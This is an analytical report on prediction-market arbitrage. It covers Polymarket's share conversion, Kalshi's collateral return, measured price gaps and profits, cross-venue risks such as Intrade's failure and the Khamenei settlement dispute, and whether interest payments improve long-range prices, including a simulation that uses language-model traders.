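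Polymarket now creates markets with unnamed placeholder outcomes and an "Other" outcome for races that new candidates may enter. A late entrant takes over one of the placeholders. Conversion also gives the trader YES shares on the placeholders, so a trader who keeps them is still covered if the late entrant wins.

### Why near-certain shares lose most of their discount

Suppose an election has six candidates, one of whom is practically certain to win. Payment is a year away, and traders want 4 percent a year for waiting, so a dollar sure to be paid then is worth *D* = 1/1.04, or 96.2 cents, today. Without conversion, a NO share on each of the other five candidates trades at that price.

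With conversion, a trader who bought all five NO shares for $4.81 would immediately get $4 back, plus a YES share on the favourite. Only 81 cents would stay tied up, and it would earn 19 cents over the year, a return of 24 percent. Traders seeking that return would bid the five shares up to $4.96, which is $4 in cash plus 96.2 cents for the YES share. Each NO share would then cost 99.2 cents.

In general, the discount on the one remaining YES share is spread across *n* − 1 NO shares, so the discount on each is

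$$\frac{1-D}{n-1}$$

With two outcomes, conversion makes no difference. With three, the NO price rises to 98.1 cents, and with eleven it rises to 99.6.

The favourite's YES share still trades at 96.2 cents, because its holder has to wait for the whole dollar. But conversion greatly lowers the sum of the YES prices. If each hopeless candidate's NO share costs 96.2 cents, their YES shares cost about 3.8 cents each, and all six YES prices add up to $1.15. If those NO shares cost 99.2 cents instead, the matching YES shares cost about 0.8 cents each, and the six prices add up to $1. PredictIt's price sums fell for the same reason when it switched to netting in 2015.

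The formula assumes that the longshots have practically no chance, that their NO shares all cost the same and that converting is free. Polymarket's program allows a conversion fee, and a trader who buys the NO shares by accepting offers also pays trading fees. Either fee would make the discount somewhat larger.

Gebele and Matthes checked the prediction against the highest near-certain prices on Polymarket, grouped by the number of weeks left. Shares in negative-risk markets traded closer to $1 than other shares at most wait lengths. Among negative-risk markets, those with six, seven or eight outcomes had higher prices than those with three, four or five, as the formula predicts. The ordering was clearest at medium and long waits, although the data were noisy at the longest waits, where there were few markets.

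Conversion may not be the only reason for this pattern. A longer list of candidates probably includes more who have no chance, and NO shares on them would be expensive even if nobody could convert. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

### The trade that still has to wait

Polymarket converts NO shares into cash and YES shares, but not the reverse. In the expensive order book for Adams, Brown and Clark, where the bids added up to $1.06, an arbitrageur can buy NO on all three for $1.94 and convert them into $2 within seconds, earning 6 cents. The arbitrageur can earn the same 6 cents with less money by buying NO on just Adams and Brown for $1.15, converting them into $1 and a YES share on Clark, and selling that share for 21 cents. The arbitrageur can then reuse the money until the bids add up to $1 or less.

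In the cheap order book, a full set of YES shares cost 95 cents, but Polymarket won't exchange it for $1 before settlement. If settlement is a year away, buying the set and holding it earns 5.3 percent, not much more than a safe investment. Conversion therefore keeps the sum of the YES prices from rising far above $1 but doesn't stop it from falling below $1.

Gebele and colleagues wrote a prototype that also converts YES shares. In a market with five outcomes, it needs about 10 percent more computation than the existing conversion, and in larger markets the difference is negligible. Placeholder outcomes are a harder problem, because a NO share on a placeholder that can't win is certain to pay out. The exchange would therefore need a final list of real outcomes before it could safely hand out NO shares.

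Polymarket's newer contracts may now let traders exchange a full set of YES shares for a dollar without waiting for the event to be settled. Dune's catalogue of Polymarket's blockchain records lists operations called horizontal splits and merges, and a horizontal merge may be this exchange. However, Dune doesn't define the term, and Polymarket describes only the conversion of NO shares in its documentation.

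### How other exchanges do it

Kalshi returns the cash but lets the trader keep the shares. Kalshi's *Collateral Return* gives the example of a trader who buys NO on Hillary Clinton becoming Secretary of State for 60 cents and NO on John Kerry for 70 cents. At least one share must pay $1, so the trader can lose at most 30 cents, and Kalshi takes only that amount instead of $1.30. At settlement, the trader gets $1 if neither is confirmed and nothing if one is.

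Unlike Polymarket's conversion, Kalshi's collateral return works even if the list of outcomes is incomplete, as long as no more than one of them can happen. YES shares on an incomplete list have no guaranteed payout, which may be why Kalshi generally returns collateral only on NO shares. An arbitrageur who buys a cheap YES set on Kalshi has to wait for settlement, as on Polymarket.

Kalshi also returns collateral on contracts with linked thresholds. Suppose a trader buys YES on more than 1 million airport security checks in a day for 80 cents and NO on more than 3 million for 70 cents. At least one of the two contracts must pay $1, so Kalshi takes 50 cents instead of $1.50.

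The drawback is that selling a share can then require cash. Suppose NO on Kerry rises to 90 cents. Kalshi explains that because the trader has already received $1 against the pair, selling the Kerry share brings in 90 cents but requires giving back $1. The trader's cash falls by 10 cents, although the total value of the account doesn't change. Kalshi warns that some traders may be unable to sell such positions, and it leaves the feature off by default for new users. It also argues that the feature makes prices more efficient by giving traders a reason to buy the cheap side, but it offers no data on this.

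Polymarket's separate US exchange lowers the collateral requirement instead of converting shares. In its example, a trader with 9,000 contracts against one candidate and 1,000 against another needs $9,000 of collateral instead of $10,000. But Polymarket says the trader can't use the freed $1,000 to add to positions in the same event. So an arbitrageur who finds an election in which the bids add up to $1.06 can use the freed money in other markets but can't use it to repeat the trade that would correct the prices. If the trader in the example has already committed the $1,000 elsewhere, the exchange also rejects an order to close the 1,000-contract bet.

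Hyperliquid, a blockchain exchange best known for cryptocurrency trading, has designed operations that let traders convert shares in both directions. According to Gebele and colleagues, a trader there can turn NO shares into YES shares, or hand in a full set of YES shares for $1. A trader can also turn YES shares into NO shares by combining operations, though this takes several steps and some extra cash along the way. If traders can use these operations freely, prices should sum to less than $1 as rarely as they sum to more. This can't be tested much yet, because Hyperliquid launched with a daily yes-or-no contract on the price of Bitcoin and left markets with more outcomes for later.

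### Where the gaps are

If conversion helps arbitrage, Polymarket should have fewer of the price gaps that traders can exploit by converting shares. Gebele and colleagues looked for these gaps by rebuilding Polymarket's order books for a sample of hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026. After every change in an order book, they checked whether a trader could buy one combination of shares and sell an equivalent combination for more, after fees.

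| | YES shares too cheap (no conversion) | NO shares too cheap (conversion possible) |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable gaps | 2,098 | 36 |
| Gaps with a known start and end | 253 | 5 |
| Median duration of those | 16 seconds | 8 seconds |

On PredictIt, prices summed to more than $1, an error that Polymarket's traders can correct by converting. That makes the 36 more striking, although Polymarket also had lower fees and no cap on positions.

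Many of the 2,098 gaps may not have been worth closing. The calculation subtracts fees but not the return traders could have earned elsewhere while waiting for settlement. It therefore counts a full set of YES shares at 97 cents with a year to run as profitable, although the trade earns only about 3 percent. This is a reason to believe that conversion matters, since it avoids the wait.

The durations are much weaker evidence. Five gaps are too few for a comparison, and a gap can close without any arbitrage if someone cancels an offer. The medians also leave out the longest gaps. Of the 624 gaps in the timing analysis, 366 were open at both the start and end of the sampled hour, so they lasted at least 50 minutes.

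Before late 2022, Polymarket used an automated market maker and had no conversion. In 51 events from that period, Gebele and colleagues found similar numbers of gaps in both directions. The contrast with 2026 fits their explanation, but much else had changed by then, including how people traded and how much money was in the markets. They don't treat the contrast as a test of conversion's effect.

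### Who took the profit

Gebele and colleagues examined 259 million trades in events listed up to the end of 2025 to find out whether traders used these opportunities. They estimate that traders earned $1.086 million through conversion. Traders earned only $32,283 by assembling full sets and holding them until settlement, even though that figure includes the earlier period.

Handing in NO shares on every outcome accounted for 19 percent of the conversion profit. Most of the rest came from converting NO shares on only some of the outcomes and then selling or keeping the YES shares, as in the example with Clark. Ten addresses earned about three quarters of the total profit. The typical profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, and more conversions lost money, which suggests growing competition.

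The split between the two kinds of profit depends partly on how Gebele and colleagues defined them. They counted a conversion only if the trader acquired the NO shares in roughly the ten seconds before it. They counted holding to settlement only if the trader assembled every outcome within ten minutes, which excludes someone who built a full set over an afternoon. In estimating conversion profits, they also valued any YES shares the trader didn't sell within about five minutes at the estimated ask, which is more than an immediate sale would bring. These choices make the exact figures uncertain, but they probably don't change which profit is larger, because the ratio is more than thirty to one.

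The total also excludes $381,748 that three addresses made in seven minutes on 12 December 2025. The trades looked like transfers between related accounts, because prices were close to 50 cents both before and after. Including them would raise the conversion profit by about a third.

Since Polymarket adopted order books, about half of the profit from holding has come from full sets of NO shares, which the traders could have converted. Gebele and colleagues don't know why the traders didn't. Some may have bought so close to the result that converting would have gained them little.

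The trade records and the order books cover different dates, so nobody can match a gap to the trader who closed it. Most gaps were of a kind traders couldn't convert, but most of the profit came through conversion. This is the pattern to expect if traders quickly take the profits they can collect immediately and leave the others alone. Confirming this would require order books and trades from the same months.

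### Why an earlier estimate was so much larger

Saguillo and colleagues estimate that arbitrage made roughly $40 million in profit in the year to April 2025, about $10.6 million from price differences within single yes-or-no questions and $29 million from linked outcomes. Gebele and colleagues find $291,424 for the same year, about a hundredth of the $29 million.

Much of the difference comes from what counts as one trade. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases a trader made within 950 blocks of each other on the blockchain. They call this about an hour, but at two seconds a block it is closer to half an hour. Suppose someone buys YES at 40 cents, good news raises the price to 50, and twenty minutes later they buy NO at 50 to lock in the gain. The two shares cost 90 cents and are sure to pay $1, so this counts as arbitrage, but the 10 cents came from a bet on the news. If the price had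 fallen to 30 cents, buying NO at 70 would have locked in a 10-cent loss, but that loss wouldn't have been subtracted from the total.

Saguillo and colleagues also counted trades that left out unlikely outcomes, and estimated what the missing shares would have cost. Arbitrageurs may well trade this way, but a trader who skips an outcome takes a risk. Gebele and colleagues count only complete sets and conversions, so they miss some trades that most people would call arbitrage. The true figure probably lies between the two, and the $29 million is better read as an upper estimate that includes some successful bets.

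In the larger estimate, Saguillo and colleagues found that traders made $17.3 million by buying NO shares across linked outcomes and $11.1 million by buying YES shares. This split is far more even than the one between conversion and holding, but it doesn't contradict the smaller study, because they didn't examine whether traders converted their NO shares or waited for settlement.

### Are gaps within a single question real?

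The $10.6 million is harder to explain, because YES and NO share one order book on Polymarket. Suppose one person offers to sell NO at 55 cents and another offers to sell YES at 40, so that the pair costs 95 cents. The exchange would treat the NO offer as a bid for YES at 45 cents and match it with the offer at 40, so a gap of this kind shouldn't last.

Gebele and colleagues tested this by recording Polymarket's live data feed for a week in May 2026. In more than 308 million messages, the YES and NO books matched exactly except in 20 isolated cases, each involving a single pair of entries. They concluded that these mismatches were data errors and left such gaps out of their estimates.

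*Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* examined 75 million order-book snapshots from 173 basketball games in February and March 2026 and found 37 such gaps within single questions. It discarded 30 of them because the game was already over, when active traders had withdrawn and only old offers were left. The other seven lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, which the study cites as a sign that they were genuine.

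That duration doesn't show whether the gaps were real, because the study checked each market every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds and assumed that whatever it saw lasted until the next snapshot. A single faulty snapshot would also appear to last about 3.6 seconds. Given how the order book works, most of these gaps seem more likely to be data errors. Even if all seven were real, a trader who put up to $100 into each would have made only $210.

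The same reasoning casts doubt on part of the $10.6 million. Saguillo and colleagues' most extreme case is a trader who bought both YES and NO for less than 2 cents each and made $58,983. The exchange would have matched two such offers with each other, so both prices were very unlikely to be available at the same time. The trader more likely bought the two at different times, or from people who had made mistakes.

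### Too few shares to buy

The basketball study found better evidence of arbitrage between separate questions about the same game. If team A wins by at least two points, it has also won the game, so a bet on that margin shouldn't cost more than a bet on the win. When it does, a trader can buy YES on A winning and NO on A winning by at least two points. At least one of the shares must pay $1, and both pay if A wins by exactly one point.

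There were 290 such gaps, nearly all during play and mostly in the final minutes. During games they lasted a median of 16 seconds, and the median return was about 1 percent. None of the pairs paid the extra dollar for a narrow win. In 77 percent of cases, there weren't enough shares at the best prices to spend even $100, and an average of about 15 pairs was available. A trader with $100 for each gap would have made $559.59 in the month. Buying everything on offer at the best prices would have raised that to $2,032.75.

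The study assumed no fees because Polymarket charged none on these markets at the time. Under the 5 percent formula that now applies to sports, the fees on the two shares would cancel a 1-cent gain unless one share cost less than about 11 cents.

Polymarket doesn't link these questions, so a trader can't convert the pair. Kalshi's rule for linked thresholds covers similar combinations. But a basketball game ends within hours, so getting the money back sooner would hardly have changed the return. The number of shares for sale limited these trades.

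## What if the venue fails, or two venues settle the same question differently?

The trades in the previous section took place on a single exchange, which could release the spare collateral when a trader's shares offset each other. A trader with offsetting shares on two exchanges has to put up the full amount on both. Rothschild and Pennock give an example from 4 p.m. on 3 October 2012, when a contract paying $1 if Mitt Romney won the presidency could be bought for 19.6 cents on Betfair and sold for 29.8 cents on Intrade.

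Someone who bought on Betfair and sold on Intrade paid Betfair 19.6 cents. Intrade required 70.2 cents, the most the trader could lose there, although a Romney win would also have made the Betfair contract pay out. In general, buying at *X* on one exchange and selling at *Y* on the other ties up

$$1-Y+X$$

which here is 89.8 cents. The trader would receive $1 after the election five weeks later, a gain of 10.2 cents before fees.

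Only one exchange ends up owing the dollar: Betfair if Romney wins and Intrade if he loses. A 10.2 percent chance of losing the whole dollar wipes out the gain. If only Intrade is in doubt and Romney has a 20 percent chance, Intrade will owe the dollar four times in five, so the trade breaks even when Intrade has a 12.8 percent chance of not paying. That figure doubles if customers of a failed exchange get half their money back. (The break-even rule earlier assumed that they get nothing.)

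An exchange that fails before the election can also eliminate the trade's profit without losing anyone's money. If Intrade had closed the next day and cashed out every contract at its market price, the 10.2-cent gain would have disappeared. The trader would have got the 70.2 cents back and been left with a bet on Romney that they could sell on Betfair for about 19.2 cents.

### Ten contracts on two exchanges

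Rothschild and Pennock followed ten contracts that both exchanges listed in 2012. Two were on Obama and Romney winning the presidency, three were on candidates for the Republican nomination, and five were on Romney winning early primaries. The prices of all ten differed between the exchanges at times. In September, the prices for Obama winning were more than 6 points apart on over half the days.

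They estimate a small trader's costs at about 3 percent on average and 6 percent at most. The maximum is Betfair's 5 percent fee on winnings plus about 1 percent for the return the money could have earned elsewhere, which was small because interest rates were low. These figures leave out the risk of an exchange failing and the currency risk of trading in pounds on Betfair and dollars on Intrade.

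To check that the prices were real, Rothschild and Pennock traded on them. On each of eight days, they chose one of two contracts at random and took offsetting positions on the two exchanges. On 16 August, for example, they bought five Obama shares on Intrade at 56.6 cents and sold five on Betfair at 63.7, slightly better than the listed prices on both. In total they put $3,686 into trades with an expected return of 6.38 percent over three months, after fees. Their largest trade, $1,841.80 for an expected gain of $135.51, had no lasting effect on the price gap between the exchanges.

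They estimated that a trader who repeated this daily could have made $15,000 to $20,000 over the last few months of the campaign. That's too little to interest most trading firms, and an individual would have had to trust two gambling companies with a lot of money.

Rothschild and Pennock thought large investors faced little risk of an exchange not paying them. The exchange would have to fail and also lose its customers' money, which it was supposed to keep separate from its own. They thought the risk mattered more to small investors, who might commit a large part of their savings.

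The gaps grew as the election approached, which is hard to explain by risk or waiting, because traders then had less time to wait and an exchange had less time to fail. Some of the difference seems to have come from slow reactions on Betfair. During the primaries, the best forecast of a Betfair price twelve hours ahead put about 60 percent of the weight on Intrade's current price and 40 percent on Betfair's.

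### What Intrade's customers got back

Romney lost, so Intrade owed the dollar in the October example. On 26 November, the CFTC sued Intrade for letting Americans trade illegal options. Intrade told its US customers to close their positions by 23 December, or it would close them at what it considered fair value, according to Fox Business' *Intrade Tells U.S. Customers to Empty Accounts After CFTC Suit*. They had until the end of the year to withdraw their money.

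On 10 March 2013, Intrade stopped all trading. It closed all remaining contracts at "fair market value" and froze withdrawals, according to the notice that Sethi (2013) reproduced the next day in *A Prediction Market Mystery*. The October trader would have had about four months to withdraw the dollar, or less than two if they lived in the United States.

Full collateral protects winners from losers who can't pay, but not from an exchange that spends the collateral. Intrade had promised to keep customers' money in separate bank accounts, but Sethi points out that nothing forced it to do so.

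In April, Intrade announced that it was $700,000 short across its own and its clients' accounts. The Irish Times' *Betting exchange plans legal action to recover $3.5 million* reported that Intrade had discovered undisclosed payments to John Delaney, a former director who had died in 2011, and to others. Its directors said they lacked documents showing what the payments were for. Because the payments appear in the 2011 accounts, the money had apparently left the company before Rothschild and Pennock did their test trades.

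To avoid liquidation, Intrade asked customers with more than $1,000 in their accounts to take half their money immediately and wait for the rest (CNNMoney, *Intrade faces liquidation*, 2013). In November it announced that it would restore all the deferred money by the 18th, according to a press release quoted in Blackman's *Updates from Intrade* (2013). If it did, those customers got all their money back, but the delay cost them about 2 percent of their balance, assuming they could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere. Rothschild and Pennock would then have been right that customers stood to lose little, but wrong to rely on the separate accounts.

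There doesn't seem to be independent confirmation that everyone was paid. When Intrade prepared to appoint a liquidator in late 2015, O'Halloran described the offer of half and the promise of the rest in *Online betting business Intrade set to be wound up next week*, but reported no repayment. The CFTC's *Release Number 7758-18* (2018) mentions almost $250,000 that Intrade and its parent company distributed to US customers, but that money came from the case over illegal options, and the CFTC does not link it to the shortfall.

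### Who holds the money now

Kalshi's customers rely on a clearing house and on US rules for protecting customers' money. Because the contracts are fully collateralised, the clearing house already holds whatever the losers will owe, though margin trading would change that. It still has to keep the money safe, and regulation doesn't guarantee quick repayment if it fails to. MF Global, a US-regulated futures broker, collapsed in October 2011. *Court Rules MF Global to Disburse Remaining $1.2 Billion* (Golovtchenko, 2014) reported that its customers were due to get all their money back, but the last of it was still outstanding in April 2014. Discounted at 5 percent a year, a dollar that arrives 29 months late is worth about 11 percent less, a loss larger than the whole gain on the Romney trade.

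Gebele and colleagues describe how Polymarket matches orders on its own computers but holds collateral in smart contracts. This should make it harder for a company that is short of cash to spend its customers' deposits. Customers depend instead on these programs working properly and on the stablecoin that pays them, a digital token designed to be worth a dollar. Suppose a trader pays 97.6 cents for offsetting shares on Kalshi and Polymarket. If the Polymarket share wins and the stablecoin has fallen to 97 cents, the trade loses money even though both exchanges have done what they promised.

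The two exchanges also decide results differently. Kalshi uses a review committee, while Polymarket lets people challenge a proposed answer before it becomes final. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) warns that one exchange may therefore reach a final result while traders can still contest the other's. The trader then holds only half of the trade, without a hedge, until the second result is final.

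Courts and regulators can also force an exchange to turn customers away even when it is solvent. US appeals courts have disagreed about Kalshi, leaving state gambling laws in conflict with federal oversight, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face Appeals Court Split* (2026). If Kalshi had to close positions in some states, customers with offsetting positions elsewhere would face the same problem as Intrade's customers in 2012.

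### The Khamenei contracts

Kalshi and Polymarket had contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would stop being Iran's supreme leader by a certain date. After an attack killed him on 28 February 2026, Kalshi paid YES holders 39.5 cents a share, while Polymarket settled a similar market as YES, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution*.

Under Kalshi's rules, if a leader left office solely because he died, the contract would settle at the last price before his death. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Kalshi told customers the rule kept it within US laws against markets that let people profit from death and assassination. Many traders felt misled, partly because Kalshi had promoted the market heavily on social media.

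Kalshi also had difficulty applying the rule, because it had to decide when Khamenei had died. It chose the time of the first strike, 1:14 a.m. Eastern. It refunded all fees and repaid the difference to people who had bought at higher prices after that, according to a statement quoted in *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*. The process took about 19 hours and two clarifications, InGame reported. On 2 March, Kalshi filed an amendment adding its treatment of deaths to its rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

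As of 3 March, Polymarket had not paid either side of its contract on whether Khamenei would be out by 28 February, because traders were still arguing about the time of his death. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) put the total wagered at more than $115 million.

Suppose an arbitrageur had bought YES on Kalshi at 38 cents and NO on Polymarket at 58 cents, expecting to collect $1 for 96 cents. Kalshi would have paid 39.5 cents and Polymarket nothing, leaving a loss of 56.5 cents. A trader holding the opposite pair, NO on Kalshi and YES on Polymarket, would have received $1.605.

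If the two contracts had the same deadline and differed only in the rule about death, Polymarket's YES share could never pay less than Kalshi's, so it should have cost more. Suppose Khamenei had a 20 percent chance of dying in office before the deadline, and Kalshi's last price before his death would be 40 cents. The fair difference between the two YES prices is then

$$0.20\times(1-0.40)=0.12$$

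or 12 cents. Anyone who treated the two contracts as identical would have seen a large arbitrage opportunity where both prices were right.

### Matching contracts across ten venues

Researchers measuring price gaps between venues therefore have to read each contract's rules. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, automated this for 102,275 events on ten venues, using data up to August 2025 and excluding sports.

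For each event, they first kept only events on other venues that were in the same category and open at the same time. They then used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and kept the 20 closest matches. Finally, they used another language model to compare the rules and identify contracts that would always pay out together, as well as pairs in which one paid only in some of the cases where the other did. A human reviewer who checked 1,000 of the second model's decisions agreed with nearly all of them, and fewer than 2 percent of the matches were false.

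About 6 percent of the events had a related contract on another venue. These events tended to run for several weeks, while the median market lasted just over a day, so gaps between venues mainly affect long-running questions.

Gebele and Matthes then compared prices on the seven venues with good enough data, using the 1,000 most heavily traded combinations of contracts. After they subtracted estimated fees and spreads, prices even in the busiest markets typically remained 2 to 4 percent away from the point where arbitrage would stop being profitable. In many pairs of equivalent contracts, the gap stayed open almost the whole time both were trading, and the same venue usually had the higher price. In other pairs, the gap was too small to cover the fees, especially on Futuur, where they assumed a fee of 6 percent.

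They also simulated a trader who started in 2022, always chose the equivalent pair with the highest yearly return, and held it until settlement. The trader made 1,219 percent in 800 days from 15 trades, or about 19 percent per trade if the trader reinvested everything. But the simulation assumes that the trader could use every venue and that each one paid according to its rules. With all the money in one pair at a time, one trade in which both sides lost would have wiped it out.

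Some of the gaps may also reflect differences in the rules. Gebele and Matthes prompted the language model to ignore far-fetched cases. If only one contract explained how to handle an unusual case, the model was to treat the two as equivalent unless the difference was realistic and important. A model following those instructions could easily ignore a difference like Kalshi's rule about death.

They did compare the rules and, where possible, the results of the matched contracts afterwards, and found one mismatch. Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature used a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's used one at LaGuardia Airport. This check gives some assurance that the contracts match in common situations but little evidence about rare ones, because most of those never happen. So two contracts can settle the same way even if they deserved slightly different prices beforehand.

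### How much of a gap can risk explain?

Before the 2024 election, the gap between Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices for Trump averaged about 3 cents and at times reached 7, according to Gebele and Matthes. Neither exchange charged a trading fee on the contract, but their rules differed. Polymarket would pay when the news networks called the race, while Kalshi would pay according to who was inaugurated in January. If Trump had won the election and died before the inauguration, YES would have paid on Polymarket but not on Kalshi.

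Gebele and Matthes point out that buying YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi was sure to pay at least $1. But Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket was 2.4 cents more expensive on average over the last month, so at those prices the pair would have cost about $1.02. The opposite pair, YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket, looked profitable at 97.6 cents, but it would have paid nothing if Trump had won and never taken office.

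The table estimates how much of this gap and the Romney gap the known costs could explain. It assumes an outside return of 5 percent a year and a trade about a month before each election, when Romney had a 20 percent chance and Trump a 60 percent chance. For Romney, it uses Betfair's highest fee and Rothschild and Pennock's cautious estimate of a 1 percent chance that the two contracts would pay differently. For Trump, it assumes a 1 percent chance that he would not be inaugurated if he won, a figure chosen for illustration.

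| | Romney, 2012 | Trump, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between venues | 10.2¢ | 2.4¢ |
| Average fee | 0.8¢ | 0 |
| Waiting for payment | 0.4¢ | 1.0¢ |
| Difference in rules | 1.0¢ | 0.6¢ |
| Left over | 8.0¢ | 0.8¢ |

The 0.8 cents left over in 2024 would disappear if traders saw a 0.8 percent chance that the exchange owing the dollar wouldn't pay. It could also disappear once a trader paid the spread on both exchanges, since the 2.4-cent gap is between average prices. The wait for payment, differences in contract wording and a modest allowance for risk are enough to explain why arbitrageurs left a gap of this size alone.

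These risks aren't enough to explain the Romney price gap. To justify passing up the trade, a trader would have needed to see an 8 percent chance of losing the whole dollar, or 16 percent if a failed exchange repaid half. Intrade closed five months later, but even then it offered customers half their money immediately. Currency risk doesn't explain much either. The trade would have lost money only if Romney won and the pound fell by more than 10 percent in five weeks.

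Limited access better explains most of the Romney gap. Betfair was hard to use from the United States, Intrade's customers were largely American, and Rothschild and Pennock thought that very few people regularly kept accounts on both. Access also divided traders in 2024, when Kalshi mainly served Americans and Polymarket operated under different restrictions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* notes that Kalshi also required named accounts and limited position sizes. Gebele and Matthes think this separation only partly explains the 2024 gap, because the two groups of traders overlapped and had much of the same information.

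All of these explain why a gap lasts, but something else has to cause it. The risk of an exchange failing makes both its YES and NO shares less attractive, but their prices still have to add up to about $1. Like a long wait, this risk can pull prices towards 50 cents, but it can't explain why one exchange's traders rate a candidate's chances more highly. Gebele and Matthes argue that differences of opinion can't explain the gaps in 2024, because everyone had access to the same news. That seems too strong, since people who read the same news often disagree about elections. If Trump's supporters were more common on one exchange than on the other, the prices would differ until enough people found it worthwhile to trade on both.

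Trading on both exchanges has since become more expensive. At late-2026 rates, a trader who accepts offers at around 50 cents on Kalshi and Polymarket pays a total of 3 cents in fees. That is enough to cancel a 3-cent price gap, even before accounting for the wait for payout, differences in contract wording or the risk that either exchange fails.

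## Does paying interest on positions improve long-range prices?

An exchange can make waiting cheaper by paying traders interest while it holds their money. Kalshi and Polymarket both pay interest on YES and NO shares, and Kalshi also pays it on cash.

Kalshi began paying interest on 10 October 2024, at 4.05 percent a year. Maresca recorded a lower rate of 3.25 percent in February 2026, and Kalshi now lists 3.50 percent. Kalshi values each account at midnight Eastern time, using each contract's last traded price, and pays the interest monthly. Only US customers qualify, and they need an average balance of at least $250.

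Polymarket followed in September 2025, but only for selected markets. It pays 4 percent a year on the value of a trader's shares in those markets, and checks that value at a random moment each hour. An earlier version of its rules listed 13 eligible events, including the 2028 presidential election, control of Congress in 2026 and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. Under those rules, Polymarket valued shares at the midpoint between bid and ask, funded the reward from its own treasury and could cap the total.

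Paying interest on a position's market value helps because the shares that tie up the most money also earn the most interest. Suppose a share is certain to pay $1 in a year and traders want a 4.36 percent return for waiting, which is the middle of the three Polymarket estimates. The share should trade at 95.8 cents without interest and 99.1 cents with 3.5 percent interest.

### What interest leaves uncovered

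Many traders could earn more elsewhere than the exchange pays in interest. The table uses the earlier example, with YES at 60 cents, NO at 41, a 10 percent fee on winnings and a 1 percent yearly chance that the venue fails. Its figures are for a trader who expects the share's price to stay about where it is and reinvests the interest.

| Return available elsewhere | Time to payment | No-trade band without interest | No-trade band with 3.5% interest |
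|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | One year | 0.538–0.663 | 0.553–0.641 |
| 5% a year | Five years | 0.415–0.839 | 0.504–0.712 |
| 10% a year | One year | 0.516–0.694 | 0.531–0.672 |
| 10% a year | Five years | 0.262–1 | 0.360–0.918 |

At five years, interest halves the band for someone who would otherwise buy bonds, but the band is still very wide for someone who would otherwise buy stocks and expects 10 percent a year. Without interest, the stock buyer wouldn't pay 60 cents for YES even if the event were certain.

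Maresca points out that the interest also varies with the share's price. A trader who buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents earns interest on $500 at first, but on $250 if the price falls to 25 cents and on $750 if it rises to 75 cents. If the original price was right, these possibilities balance out, so the interest is uncertain but no lower on average.

A Treasury bond returns the buyer's stake as well as paying interest, but a losing share pays nothing at settlement. Two years of interest on a 60-cent share comes to about 4 cents, far less than the 60 cents the buyer may lose. The risk of that loss limits how much cautious traders buy, though it hardly matters for near-certain shares. A bond that matures in 2028 would also fix the return now, whereas both exchanges can change their rates at any time, so a trader who buys a 2028 election contract today can't count on earning 3.5 or 4 percent until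 it settles.

### Maresca's experiment

When Maresca wrote, no contract lasting much more than a year had both opened and settled since Kalshi began paying interest. Maresca therefore simulated a market, using ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 language model as traders. Each had $10,000 and instructions to maximise its final wealth. The prompts gave five of them a high tolerance for risk and five a medium one. (Pilot sessions also included cautious traders, but Maresca dropped them because they rarely bought shares.)

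The event's true probability was either 5 or 95 percent, which Maresca didn't reveal. Each trader instead saw the result of 200 random draws made with that probability. A trader who saw 12 successes could estimate the chance at about 6 percent. The traders then placed orders over ten rounds in an order book that worked like Kalshi's and Polymarket's. When trading closed, each trader divided its remaining cash between a safe investment and a riskier one modelled on the US stock market.

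In half of the sessions, the event was four days away, so the outside investments returned almost nothing. In the other half, it was two years away, and over that time the safe investment returned 8 percent and the risky one returned 20 percent on average. In half of the sessions at each length, shares also earned the safe rate on their market value. Maresca ran 100 sessions of each kind.

| | Four days, no interest | Four days, interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, interest |
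|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of final price | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Wealth in shares at the close | 74.9% | 74.4% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final spread | 1.3¢ | 1.1¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |
| Trading volume | $135,239 | $143,590 | $120,057 | $157,395 |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error. With interest, it added only 0.12, so interest removed about 83 percent of the effect. Interest also raised the share of wealth that traders put into two-year contracts from 16.9 to 61.6 percent. Without interest, traders with a high tolerance for risk kept less than half of their wealth in two-year contracts, compared with more than 80 percent in the other three versions.

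The effect on participation is too large to be due to chance, but the effect on accuracy is much less certain. Maresca estimates that interest removed 0.60 points of error, but the reported p-value of 0.022 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points. Averaged over all ten rounds, the wait added 0.32 points of error and interest removed 0.19 of them, a reduction that could be due to chance.

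The result also depends on which price Maresca used. The main figures use the last trade, as Kalshi does. With the midpoint between the final bid and ask, the wait added 0.40 points to the error, and neither that increase nor the improvement from interest was statistically significant. One possible reason is that trades happen at the bid or the ask, so a wider spread can push the last price further from the truth without moving the midpoint. Spreads can't be the whole explanation, because they stayed wide when Maresca paid interest and the error still fell.

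### Why was the error so small?

The 0.72 points are far below the roughly 6 points that Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicted, and below the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found on Intrade. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have considerably overstated the problem. One suggested reason is that the simulated traders, unlike real ones, had equally good information at both horizons.

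But Page and Clemen measured how far prices leaned towards 50 cents, while Maresca measured the average size of the error in either direction, which can hide a lean. Suppose an event has a 5 percent chance, and half of the short markets end at 3 cents and half at 7. The average error is 2 points. If a longer wait raised every price by 2 cents, the markets would end at 5 and 9 cents, and the average error would still be 2 points. If the errors in Maresca's four-day markets followed a bell curve centred on the truth, prices would have to shift by about 2.2 points to add 0.72 to the average error. That shift is still well below 6, but it is three times the headline figure.

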